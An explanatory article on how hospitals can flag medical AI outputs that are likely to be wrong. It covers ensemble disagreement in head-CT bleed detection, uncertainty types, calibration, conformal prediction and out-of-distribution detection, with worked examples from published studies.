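# Warning Clinicians When a Medical AI Output Is Likely to Be Wrong

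## What is a runtime flag on a clinical AI output, and what is it for?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to look for disease on scans, to estimate a patient's risk of getting worse and, more recently, to answer medical questions. All of these systems are sometimes wrong, and a wrong output usually looks the same on the screen as a right one. A runtime flag is a tool's warning to a clinician, at the moment of use, that a particular output is likely to be wrong.

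Software that detects bleeding inside the skull might label a head CT scan "no bleed" when five other models, trained separately for the same task, all find a bleed in it. The radiologist then sees the software's answer with a notice of decreased confidence, sets that answer aside and reads the scan as usual. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, designed this check at Stanford University and ran it on 2,919 head CTs. The software being checked, called the *primary model*, was a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its maker doesn't disclose its design or training data, so the warning had to come from outside the software.

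A flag concerns the software's output, unlike a clinical alarm, which concerns the patient. For example, the RapidAI product described in Radiology Business' *FDA greenlights intracranial hemorrhage AI* raises an alarm when it notifies neuroradiologists of a suspected bleed. A flag on a "no bleed" output gives the clinician reason to worry more about the patient, while a flag on a "bleed" output gives reason to worry somewhat less.

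Flags also differ from monitoring average performance. Radiology departments that monitor their AI mostly do it afterwards, by comparing past outputs with labels that radiologists assign by hand. Fang and colleagues note that these reviews cover small samples because labelling is slow. A review can show that a tool has got worse over several months, and the hospital can then have it retrained or withdraw it, but the review does not help the radiologist with the scan now on the screen. The same signal can serve both purposes, though. If the five checking models disagreed with the product more often from one month to the next, that might point to a new scanner or a change in the mix of patients.

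### Why clinicians cannot easily do this unaided

For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues interviewed 11 Belgian physicians, five of them radiologists, in late 2025. One radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Physicians described tools that always return an answer, even when a doctor would stay undecided or keep several diagnoses open. They hoped AI would help most in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, where they also trusted its outputs least. Eleven interviews, seven of them with staff of one hospital, are thin evidence of how common this view is, and four of the physicians had never used AI in practice.

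But the complaint does fit the products. The head-CT software that Fang and colleagues checked returns a yes or a no and marks suspicious slices, so an obvious negative and a borderline one get the same label. A language model's wording can be even more misleading. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) gives the example of a model validated on skin images that interprets a pathology slide in the same confident clinical language, without any indication that it hasn't been tested on slides.

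A clinician could re-check every output, but that would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians often end up verifying each result meticulously. In Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, the lead developer of the head-CT check blames this extra burden for lost efficiency, misdiagnoses and reluctance to use AI at all. A flag is meant to direct clinicians' limited time for checking to the outputs that most need it.

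### What a flag can report

A flag has to rely on indirect signs of error, because nobody knows the right answer yet when the output is used. There are three main kinds of sign.

*The input is unfamiliar.* An out-of-distribution case is one unlike those the model was trained on, such as an infant's scan given to a model built from adult scans. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* describes an extreme test in which a model is given a chest X-ray and asked to diagnose a knee injury, to see whether its answer mentions that the relevant information is missing. A model may still read the infant's scan correctly. This kind of flag means only that the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right this time.

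*The model's output does not clearly support one answer.* Its scores may be near 50%, or several models may disagree about the same case. The head-CT check uses disagreement between models. When Fang and colleagues examined the scans on which the models disagreed, they typically found subtle bleeds or features that look like blood, such as calcification or a tumour.

*The case is of a kind the model often gets wrong.* The input can be familiar and the model's scores decisive. On 138 of the 2,919 scans, the commercial product was wrong and all five checking models agreed with it, mostly because a bleed was extremely faint or something else looked very much like one. Checking for disagreement cannot catch these errors. A record of past failures might, if the risky kind of case can be recognised in advance. For example, a tool could flag scans with heavy calcification if the record showed that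 the model often got them wrong, but it could not flag "scans with a bleed the software has missed". This weakness is called brittleness, a model's tendency to fail on particular kinds of input, or after changes that should not matter (such as rewording a question), despite good average performance.

### Ambiguity in the case and gaps in the model

Researchers usually divide the uncertainty in an output into two types. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is ambiguity in the case itself, where even a very good model could not determine the answer from the available data. *Epistemic uncertainty* is a gap in what the model has learned, which more or better training data could in principle close.

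*Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data*, which estimates allergy risk from a US health survey, contains an example of each kind of uncertainty. For people with middling levels of IgE (an antibody involved in allergy) and normal counts of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell), the model puts the probability of sensitization at 44%. This group includes both sensitized and unsensitized people, and a larger survey would still find both. For people with low IgE and markedly raised eosinophils, the estimate is uncertain because it rests on just 36 participants.

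The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Hekler and Buettner argue that a clinician facing aleatoric uncertainty should manage the risk and accept that biology varies, whereas epistemic uncertainty is a reason to gather more data, consult an expert or avoid automating the decision. *CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) turns this into rules for software. If epistemic uncertainty passes a threshold and an input is missing, the system requests that input. If aleatoric uncertainty is high although the data are complete and the model's explanation of its output is stable, the system discourages further tests. If total uncertainty multiplied by the clinical stakes exceeds a safety limit, the system passes the decision to a person, which is known as deferral. The framework is a design proposal with no patient data to support it.

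Most clinical systems merge both types into one confidence score, and a small calculation shows what goes missing. Suppose a tool averages two models. For patient A, both give a 50% chance of a bleed. For patient B, one gives 0% and the other 100%. The screen reads 50% each time. A standard formula separates them:

H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty, and θ stands for which model is right. The first term on the right is the average of the models' individual uncertainties and is treated as the aleatoric part. The second, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree and is treated as the epistemic part. The equation gives 1 = 1 + 0 for patient A and 1 = 0 + 1 for patient B. Patient A's scan is ambiguous to both models. For patient B, one of the models must be badly wrong, and a human reader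 might see the right answer at a glance.

In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are much harder to separate. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, point out that experts disagree even about a case like patient B, where epistemic uncertainty is maximal if defined as disagreement between candidate models but close to minimal if defined by how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. Estimates of the two kinds also tend to move together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, across a wide range of methods, in which the rank correlation between them ran from 0.8 to 0.999, where 1 means that both put the cases in exactly the same order. A screen showing both estimates would therefore mostly repeat the same information. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reports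 a substantially lower correlation on five benchmarks when separate parts of a model are trained, one on prediction errors and the other on ambiguity in the labels.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that unaccounted-for bias in a model inflates the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and shrinks the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The clinician would then attribute uncertainty to the difficulty of the case when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and might accept a doubt that a colleague could have resolved.

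The word "irreducible" poses a further problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty remains however much of the usual training data is added, but disappears after one observation of a different kind. A loose electrode on a heart tracing is a similar, everyday case. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* counts the lost signal as aleatoric because no better model could recover it from that recording, but a nurse can reattach the lead and record again. So where the tool can supply it, a bedside message such as "repeat the recording" or "this result is missing" is probably more useful than a label naming the type of uncertainty.

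### Calibration and discrimination

Many flags start from an estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. This estimate can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the estimates are well calibrated, about 10% of the outputs given a 10% chance of error turn out wrong. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates wrong outputs from right ones, regardless of its numerical values.

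If two of ten outputs are wrong, a score that gives every output a 20% chance of error is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, so it offers no way to choose which outputs to flag. Another score might give the two wrong outputs a 60% chance of error and the eight right ones 50%. It is badly calibrated, because half of the outputs rated 50% should be wrong and none is. Yet flagging every output above 55% would catch both errors without any false alarms.

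Discrimination matters more for deciding which outputs to flag. Calibration matters once a clinician reads the number itself, or a hospital uses it to decide how much risk to accept. Poor calibration is also easier for a developer to repair. Relabelling 60% as 100% and 50% as 0% would fix the second score, but relabelling can't fix the first, because it contains no information about which outputs are wrong.

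### The four outcomes of a flag

Once a tool turns its score into a yes-or-no flag, every output falls into one of four groups. The counts below come from the Stanford head-CT data, with any disagreement among the five checking models treated as a flag.

| | Primary model's output is wrong | Primary model's output is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | Error flagged: 454 | Correct output flagged (false alarm): 848 |
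| **No flag** | Error missed: 138 | Correct output left alone: 1,479 |

Two ratios summarise the table. *Flag sensitivity* is the share of the primary model's errors that are flagged, here 454 of 592, or 77%. *Flag precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, here 454 of 1,302, or 35%. About two in three flags were false alarms, even though 45% of scans in the collection showed bleeding and the product was wrong on a fifth of all scans.

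Errors are much rarer in ordinary practice. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* covers a UK teleradiology company where the software labelled 1,150 scans as free of bleeding and was wrong on 16. At Stanford, the any-disagreement rule flagged 78% of the wrong "no bleed" outputs and 45% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would catch about 12 of the 16 misses in the UK scans and raise about 510 false alarms. The real figures would differ because the cases differ, but unless the checking models performed dramatically better, false alarms would still far outnumber the errors caught.

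Fang and colleagues avoid much of this by flagging a "no bleed" output only when all five models contradict it. The balance still depends on how common bleeding is. At a prevalence of 30%, they estimate a relative accuracy gain of 3.4% for "no bleed" outputs and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. At 5%, the gain shrinks to 0.41% and the false-alarm rate is 1.4%. Both gains assume that a radiologist who looks again always gets the answer right. Inpatient wards look like the better candidate, because Stanford's own figures in the paper show bleeding on about 35% of inpatient scans and 6.5% of scans from emergency units. Stanford Medicine, however, places the favourable result in emergency departments.

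The two bad cells of the table, missed errors and false alarms, each contribute to a known human failing. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An error without a flag encourages it, especially if the screen shows that five out of five models agree, and Fang and colleagues are particularly concerned about this false confidence. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to warnings after seeing many, most of them unhelpful, and every false alarm adds to that exposure. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces missed errors but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both requires a score that better separates wrong outputs from correct ones.

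## How can a model's own uncertainty be turned into a warning?

A model that labels a scan "bleed" or "no bleed" usually computes a probability for each label and displays the more probable one. The simplest flag uses the displayed label's probability. For instance, a hospital could flag every scan where that probability is below 80%.

A predicted risk leads to a right or wrong call only once someone picks a cut-off for acting on it, such as treating everyone above 50%. If a tool gives a patient a 10% risk of dying within a month and the patient dies, the tool wasn't necessarily wrong, because one in ten such patients would be expected to die. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, point out that once there is a cut-off, uncertainty can mean either that the estimate is close to an even chance or that it is unstable, so that it would have come out quite differently if the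 developers had trained the model on somewhat different patients.

### Recalibrating the raw probability

Neural networks often produce probabilities that are too extreme. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case. The team trained five copies of a standard image-recognition network to tell abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract. The 837 images used for development all had the same resolution, and the 5,909 test images had other resolutions. The networks' averaged answer was right on 68% of the test images, but its confidence was on average about 17 percentage points too high.

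*Temperature scaling* is a common repair. Just before its final step, a two-label network has an unbounded score z, which it converts into a probability. Temperature scaling divides z by a single number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

The developer chooses the temperature, T, that best fits the probabilities to labelled cases kept out of training. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. In the endoscopy study the best value was about 3, which would turn a raw 95% into 73%.

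Scaling brings the model's stated confidence closer to how often it is right, but it leaves the cases in the same order. If a hospital flags the least confident tenth of outputs, it flags the same images before and after scaling. If it flags everything under 80%, scaling produces many more flags, but a cut-off of 98.5% on the raw probabilities would have flagged the same images. Accordingly, Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues found that scaling removed most of the calibration error but left the AUROC at 0.72. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, and guessing would score 0.5.

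The repair also needs labelled cases from the new setting, so a hospital without labelled images of its own could not do it. To test how stable the repair was, the team repeatedly fitted T on 30% of the test images (nearly 1,800).

### What expected calibration error hides

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The evaluator sorts outputs into bins by confidence (15 bins in the endoscopy study) and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were right:

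ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is one bin, |Bₘ| is the number of outputs in it, N is the total number of outputs, acc is the bin's accuracy and conf is its average confidence. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 outputs, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and a second bin holds the other 40, with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. On the endoscopy images, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.172 to 0.036.

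A low ECE can hide serious problems because it averages within each bin. Imagine 100 outputs with 80% confidence, half from an old scanner and half from a new one. If all 50 from the new scanner are right but only 30 of the 50 from the old one are, the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Bins with few outputs also barely affect the ECE. When Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues tested on images drawn at random from the same pool as the training images, the ECE was 0.015, but confidence in the worst bin was off by 0.223, an unstable figure because that bin held few images. The ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, so the earlier score that gave every output a 20% chance of error would have an ECE of zero.

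### Comparing several versions of a model

Another approach is to measure how much a prediction changes between versions of the model. Kompa and colleagues illustrate this with two patients from a public heart-disease dataset. They drew 1,000 random samples of the data and fitted a logistic regression (a standard statistical risk model) to each. The model fitted to the full data predicted a risk of 55% for the first patient and 65% for the second. Across the 1,000 refitted models, the standard deviation of the predicted risk was 7.6% for the first patient and 15.3% for the second. They suggest flagging the second patient as needing more information before a decision.

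Whether that is the right patient to flag depends on the decision. Suppose a clinic treats everyone above 50%. If both spreads are roughly bell-shaped, about a quarter of the refitted models would put the 55% patient below the cut-off, compared with about a sixth for the 65% patient. The treatment decision is less certain for the patient with the narrower spread because that patient is closer to the cut-off. A flag for doubtful decisions should therefore use both the spread and the distance to the cut-off.

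With neural networks, developers usually train a handful of models instead of a thousand. They start each model from different random values or train it on a different portion of the data, then average the probabilities from this *ensemble*. The entropy of that average, the uncertainty measure introduced earlier, is the score used for flagging. Unlike the five outside models in the Stanford head-CT check, an ensemble's members usually share a design and much of their training data.

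*Monte Carlo dropout* requires training only one network instead of several. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's internal units, and developers normally use it only during training. In this method, the software leaves dropout on when analyzing a case, runs the same case perhaps five or ten times with different units switched off, and measures how much the answers vary.

The extra computation an ensemble needs can bring little benefit. Accuracy was 85.2% on the quarter of endoscopy images with the lowest ensemble entropy, and 84.3% on the quarter where a single network was most confident.

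### Trading coverage for accuracy

If the software gives no answer on the cases where its uncertainty is highest, its accuracy on the rest usually goes up. The endoscopy study shows by how much. Coverage is the share of images that still get an answer, and the rest count as flagged. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts.

| Coverage | Accuracy on answered images | Flag sensitivity | Flag precision |
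|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.3% | – | – |
| 75% | 72.7% | 35% | 45% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 65% | 41% |
| 25% | 85.2% | 88% | 37% |

Accuracy rose from 0.683 on all images to 0.852 on the quarter where the model was most confident. But flagging images at random would have given a precision of 32%, so the entropy score was only moderately better than chance at finding errors. The best row for a hospital depends largely on how many warnings its clinicians can handle.

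The errors left in the most confident quarter are also mostly the more dangerous kind, abnormal images labelled normal. Sensitivity, the share of abnormal images that the model labelled abnormal, was only 0.611 there, while specificity, the share of normal images it labelled normal, was 0.985. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that the quarter contained about 525 abnormal images, of which the model labelled roughly 200 normal. It labelled only about 14 normal images abnormal.

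In a study by Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues, about 18% of the images that the model confidently labelled normal were abnormal, while about 4% of its confident "abnormal" labels were wrong. These error rates don't support the study's conclusion that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases", because a hospital that skipped expert review of those cases would miss a lot of disease.

This test was deliberately hard. There were few development images, and resolution may be correlated with differences in anatomy or disease. When training and test images were drawn at random from the same pool, the model was right on every image in the quarter where it was most confident. So the score worked best in a setting where the model was wrong on only 3% of all images.

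### Conformal prediction

The 80% cut-off at the start of this section was arbitrary. *Conformal prediction* derives the cut-off from an error rate that the hospital chooses. Its output is a *prediction set*, a list of the labels that remain plausible for a case. Take a tolerated error of 10% and a head-CT model with two labels:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training. Suppose there are 19.
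2. Give each case a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave the truth 95%, the score is 0.05.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For n cases and a tolerated error α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score.
4. For a new case, compute 1 minus the probability of each possible label. Every label at or below the threshold goes into the set.

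If the 18th smallest score is 0.70, a label needs a probability of at least 30% to enter the set. The software flags any scan whose set doesn't contain exactly one label. A scan with 85% for "bleed" and 15% for "no bleed" gets the set {bleed} and no flag, while a scan with 60% and 40% gets both labels and is flagged. With a more accurate model, the threshold might be 0.40, so a label would need at least 60%. A scan with 55% and 45% would then get an empty set and also be flagged. The sepsis model COMPOSER uses conformal prediction to decide which cases to label indeterminate.

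With two labels and this score, the result is the same as flagging every output at or below a certain confidence. A threshold of 0.70 flags everything with a confidence of 70% or less. Conformal prediction therefore can't rescue a score that ranks cases badly. Its contribution is a guarantee:

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, the score of its true label is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the combined order. The probability that it lands among the lowest 18 is therefore 18/20, or 90%. This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, though a bad model produces more sets with two labels.

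#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average over patients. Kompa and colleagues compare it to quoting the average five-year survival for a cancer instead of estimating survival for the patient in the room. The prediction sets could include the correct answer 95% of the time for nine-tenths of patients and 45% of the time for the rest, and the average would still be 90%. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each patient without making assumptions about the data.

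The average also runs over the possible choices of calibration cases. With only 19 calibration cases, a hospital would by chance get a threshold that gives prediction sets with true coverage below 80% about one time in twelve. A larger calibration set makes this much less likely.

The new case must also be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that the cases were equally likely to have appeared in any order. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a change in how staff prepare samples can break this condition, but the software will keep producing sets as usual.

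Even when the guarantee holds, it's easy to misread, because it covers all cases together, while clinicians mostly care about how often a single-label answer is wrong. Suppose set coverage is 90% across 100 patients, of whom 60 get a single label and 40 get both. The 40 sets with both labels must contain the correct one, so all ten errors fall among the 60 single-label answers. The error rate among these unflagged answers is 16.7%, although the hospital asked for 10%. If there are no empty sets, this rate equals the overall error rate divided by the share of cases with a single label, so it rises as the model abstains more at the same α.

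### TRUECAM: conformal prediction in pathology

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, a preprint by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes TRUECAM, a system that combines conformal prediction with checks on the input. It works with pathology models that distinguish two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, on digitised tissue slides. TRUECAM cuts each slide into small tiles and discards those that don't help tell the two cancers apart, which removed two-thirds of the tiles in the training data. It also changes the model's network so that images unlike the training images stay far from them in the network's internal representation. This makes it easier to reject slides outside the model's scope, such as one from a bladder tumour.

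The preprint's main test used 941 slides, one per patient, from a US research collection. The team trained 20 networks on different random portions of the data. For each network, the team split the remaining patients 500 times into 100 for calibration and 89 for testing. The original network misclassified about 14 of the 89 test patients on average. With the tolerated error set at 5%, TRUECAM misclassified fewer than four and gave no answer on about 15.

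The abstentions account for only part of the improvement, because the other changes had already made the network more accurate. The paper's accuracy figures suggest that the network made about nine errors in 89 patients before the conformal step. By that rough estimate, the 15 abstentions prevented a little over five errors, so about one in three patients passed to a pathologist would otherwise have had a wrong answer.

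Setting the tolerated error at 1% left far more patients without a definite answer. At that setting, a version without the tile filter was wrong on 1.9% of the patients who got a definite answer. But the reported gains over Monte Carlo dropout imply that only about 32 of the 89 patients got a correct definite answer, and most of the others got none. The threshold formula helps to explain why. With 100 calibration patients and an α of 1%, the threshold is the 100th smallest score, so the worst calibration patient sets the cut-off for everyone.

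Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when exchangeability fails, by adding an equal number of patients with cancers from outside the lung. Without screening, set coverage fell to 0.478 against a target of 0.95. The prediction sets can contain only the two lung-cancer labels, so they are always wrong for a patient with, for example, bladder cancer. With half the patients out of scope, the expected coverage is half of 0.95, or 0.475. Screening can restore coverage, but to catch 99% of the out-of-scope cases, the system had to reject 39% of the valid ones. The team therefore added a step that makes the prediction sets larger to allow for some undetected out-of-scope slides, which means more abstentions.

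For a second collection of 416 patients, the team calibrated the tool on 100 patients from that collection. A hospital would likewise need its own set of confirmed diagnoses before using such a tool. Vanderbilt Health, where some of the developers work, says the version published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026 adds tests on slides from a Hong Kong hospital and on cancers of other organs, including breast, brain and kidney. In the preprint, the team did not test how pathologists handle the cases the tool passes to them.

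### CURA: training a model to be less sure of its errors

Another approach is to change how the model learns. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that read a patient's discharge summary and estimate the risk of one outcome, such as death within seven days of leaving hospital. It first fine-tunes a language model on the notes in the usual way, then freezes it and trains 32 small classifiers on top, averaging their estimates and adding two penalties.

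One penalty targets confident errors. Let a be the probability that the model gives to what actually happened, and u the entropy of its estimate on a scale from 0 to 1. For each patient the penalty is proportional to

−(1 − a) log u − a log(1 − u)

If the model predicts a 2% risk of death for a patient, u is about 0.14. The penalty is about 0.19 if the patient survives and 1.92 if the patient dies. The other penalty pulls each estimate towards the outcome rate among the 100 or 200 training patients with the most similar notes. The pull is strongest when those patients had mixed outcomes.

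Wang and colleagues tested CURA on five outcomes in MIMIC-IV, a database of records from one hospital centre. For seven-day mortality, with about 323,000 hospital stays and a biomedical language model called BioGPT, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.892. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), fell from 0.032 to 0.015, where lower is better. The score was 0.029 with an ensemble and 0.034 with Monte Carlo dropout. But the ensemble involved retraining only the small classifiers on top of one frozen language model, so the comparison may understate what a full ensemble can do.

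The rarity of the outcome makes CURA's Brier score of 0.015 look better than it is. Only 0.88% of the patients died within seven days, and giving every patient a risk of 0.88% would produce a better (lower) score of about 0.009. The same is true of the other four outcomes with BioGPT. A constant estimate can't tell patients apart, which CURA does well for deaths after discharge, but CURA's probabilities are evidently still far from calibrated. One likely cause is that the training gives extra weight to the rare outcome, which inflates the predicted risks. The paper compares CURA with ensembles and dropout but not with simple recalibration, so it's unclear how much of the improvement recalibration alone would have achieved.

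Wang and colleagues also measure "false reassurance," which is the share of patients with the outcome whose predicted risk and uncertainty were both below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five outcomes. However, the uncertainty here is just the entropy of the predicted risk, so for a low-risk patient, an entropy below 0.1 means a risk below about 1.3%. When an outcome is this rare, flagging high uncertainty would mostly pick out patients with raised risk, whom the risk estimate already identifies.

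### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A model can only divide its probability among the labels it has. Vanderbilt Health gives the example of a network trained to recognise African mammals, which may confidently call a South American jaguar a "leopard" because it has no label for "unknown". Similarly, a model that only distinguishes two lung cancers must split 100% of its probability between them, even if the slide shows a bladder tumour.

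The probability mostly reflects how far a case lies from the boundary between the labels, and it is a poor guide to whether the model has learned from similar cases. An unfamiliar image can get 99% if it falls far from the boundary on either side. Some networks make this worse by giving very different images nearly the same internal representation, a problem known as feature collapse. Kompa and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a properly calibrated model should report high uncertainty for inputs outside the usual range of its training data, but calibration on familiar cases doesn't ensure this. The endoscopy networks were well calibrated on test images from the same pool as the training images but badly overconfident on images from outside it.

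Ordinary training also encourages overconfidence, because it rewards the model for raising the probability of a correct label from 95% to 99%, even though the answer stays the same. Wang and colleagues note that fine-tuning often makes a model both more accurate and more overconfident.

A model can also be confidently wrong on familiar kinds of cases. If the network cannot detect a faint bleed, it treats the scan as normal and gives "no bleed" a high probability. Recalibration cannot help, because it adjusts all scans with the same score in the same way. An ensemble helps only if one of its members detects the bleed, and models with similar training tend to miss the same things. Even the separately trained models in the Stanford check shared some of the product's errors.

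A model's uncertainty carries some information about its errors. In the endoscopy study, the average entropy was 0.406 for wrong answers and 0.290 for right ones. The difference was highly statistically significant because there were so many images, but the two groups overlapped heavily. A random wrong answer had higher entropy than a random right one only about 65% of the time, where 50% would be chance. A hospital using this score would have to flag more than three-quarters of all images to catch the roughly 200 abnormal ones that the model confidently called normal.

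## How can a tool recognise a case of a kind the model tends to get wrong?

The endoscopy networks labelled about 200 abnormal images "normal" with high confidence. To catch errors like these, a tool needs evidence that the primary model's probability doesn't contain. This evidence can come from the input, the model's training data, a record of the model's past mistakes, or the answers of other models that do the same task.

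### Checking the input

The cheapest check happens before the primary model runs. For a chest X-ray tool meant for adults, the software could work like this:

1. Read the patient's age, the body part and the direction of the X-ray beam from the image file, and compare them with the tool's intended use.
2. Measure the image's sharpness and contrast, and check that both lungs are fully in view.
3. If something fails, show the reason, such as "patient is under 18" or "lower lungs cut off".

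*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier benchmark that lists three kinds of input worth rejecting: incorrectly prepared images, images showing a disease or artefact absent from the model's training data, and unrelated images such as cat pictures. Simple rules should stop many of the badly prepared and unrelated images, but they won't catch an unfamiliar disease on a sharp, correctly labelled scan.

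The file may also lack the information that the rules use. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 3,000 public X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. The files recorded the patient's age for only 468 of them and sex for 1,254. A hospital's own files are probably more complete, since publishers of medical datasets often remove personal details, but the tool still needs a rule for missing information.

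A good input check shows staff what to fix. It causes more trouble when they can't fix the problem, as happened in Thailand when a tool rejected retinal photographs. An input check also doesn't replace the other checks. In their 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues treat flawed data and poor image quality as threats separate from the uncertainty that their head-CT check measures.

### Measuring distance from the training data

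Before a neural network chooses a label, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Out-of-distribution detection often works by comparing a new image's features with those of the training images. A common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here z is the new image's features, μ is the average over the training images, and Σ describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features are unrelated, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation before combining them. A difference of 6 counts as 3 if the standard deviation is 2, and as 1 if the standard deviation is 6. The developer then picks a cut-off distance, and the tool flags every image beyond it. For example, if the cut-off is set so that 95% of familiar images fall below it, the tool will flag about 5% of familiar images.

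Gutbrod and colleagues tested how well 24 detectors separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones, using 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. When the unfamiliar images showed something absent from training, such as a new cancer or surgical instrument, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.96. It combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network. The second-best detector scored 0.81, and the model's own top probability scored 0.53, barely better than guessing. One network's average confidence in the label "grasper" was 79% on familiar surgical videos and 94% on videos of robotic instruments absent from its training data.

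The score of 0.96 probably overstates how well the best detector recognises new medical content. The early layers of a network respond to colours and edges, which change with the scanner or the stain. The detector scored 0.99 on slides that differed mainly in the scanner. It was also almost perfect when the cell type, species, scanner and hospital all changed together, but did much worse on a different cell type from the same scanner and hospital. Setting up the detector also requires examples of unfamiliar data, and a hospital can't collect these for every surprise in advance.

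*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that a network learns features that help it separate the labels it knows, and these may not include whatever makes a new case unusual. In Gutbrod and colleagues' surgical videos, for example, light smoke away from the instruments hardly changed the features of a network trained to recognise instruments. That was harmless, but an unfamiliar tumour could go unnoticed for the same reason.

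#### Unfamiliar cases can still be right

Even detecting unfamiliar cases perfectly would not be the same as detecting errors. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that when a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, all the hospital's scans are technically out-of-distribution, but the model may fail on only some of them.

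An image can differ from a model's training data without being harder for the model to assess. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Averaged over ten findings, one network's AUROC rose from 0.83 on NIH images to 0.89 on images from Hanoi, probably because panels of five radiologists had labelled the Hanoi images, while the NIH labels came from text-mining reports. A detector sensitive to the change of hospital could have flagged nearly every Hanoi image, even though the network ranked them at least as well as the NIH images.

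### Learning from past mistakes

A record of errors gives more direct evidence. To turn it into a flag, a developer can:

1. Run the primary model on labelled cases that played no part in its training.
2. Mark each output as right or wrong.
3. Search for groups of cases with an unusually high error rate, such as scans with heavy calcification.
4. Check the error rate of each suspicious group on fresh cases.
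5. Write a rule that flags new cases belonging to the groups that pass.

The check on fresh cases matters because a search across many groups will find some that look error-prone by chance. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of cases of every kind. A group of 20 cases still has about a 4% chance of containing five or more errors, which is at least two and a half times the average rate. A developer who searched 200 such groups would expect to find eight or nine with that many errors.

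The developer can train a second model, a *learned error predictor*, on the same record instead of writing rules. The predictor receives the case and the primary model's output, and estimates the chance that the output is wrong. Some systems then hide doubtful outputs, or show how the primary model did on similar past cases. Both rules and predictors need plenty of recorded errors, so they are hardest to build for models that make few errors. The 16 missed bleeds in the UK teleradiology audit would be far too few to learn from.

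Rare conditions are an obvious group to examine. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López (2026) tested models that label intensive-care patients' conditions. The models were often uncertain when right and confident when wrong, particularly for conditions with few training examples. Setting aside the most uncertain predictions could therefore make performance on the rest substantially worse. The usual summary measures can hide this because they average over conditions.

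#### Error patterns change between hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues tried to improve an error predictor with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to an output. They reasoned that an output might be less trustworthy if the map spread beyond the chest. They fitted the predictor on half of the NIH test patients, using the distance between the network's score and its cut-off, the stability of the output under small changes to the image, and how concentrated the saliency map was on the chest.

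For one of the two networks, adding the saliency measure lowered the predictor's AUROC in Hanoi by 0.023. At the NIH, after accounting for the other two signals, that network's reported findings were slightly more often wrong when the map was concentrated on the chest, so the predictor treated concentration as a warning sign. In Hanoi, however, concentrated maps were associated with correct findings. For the other network, adding the measure made almost no difference at any hospital.

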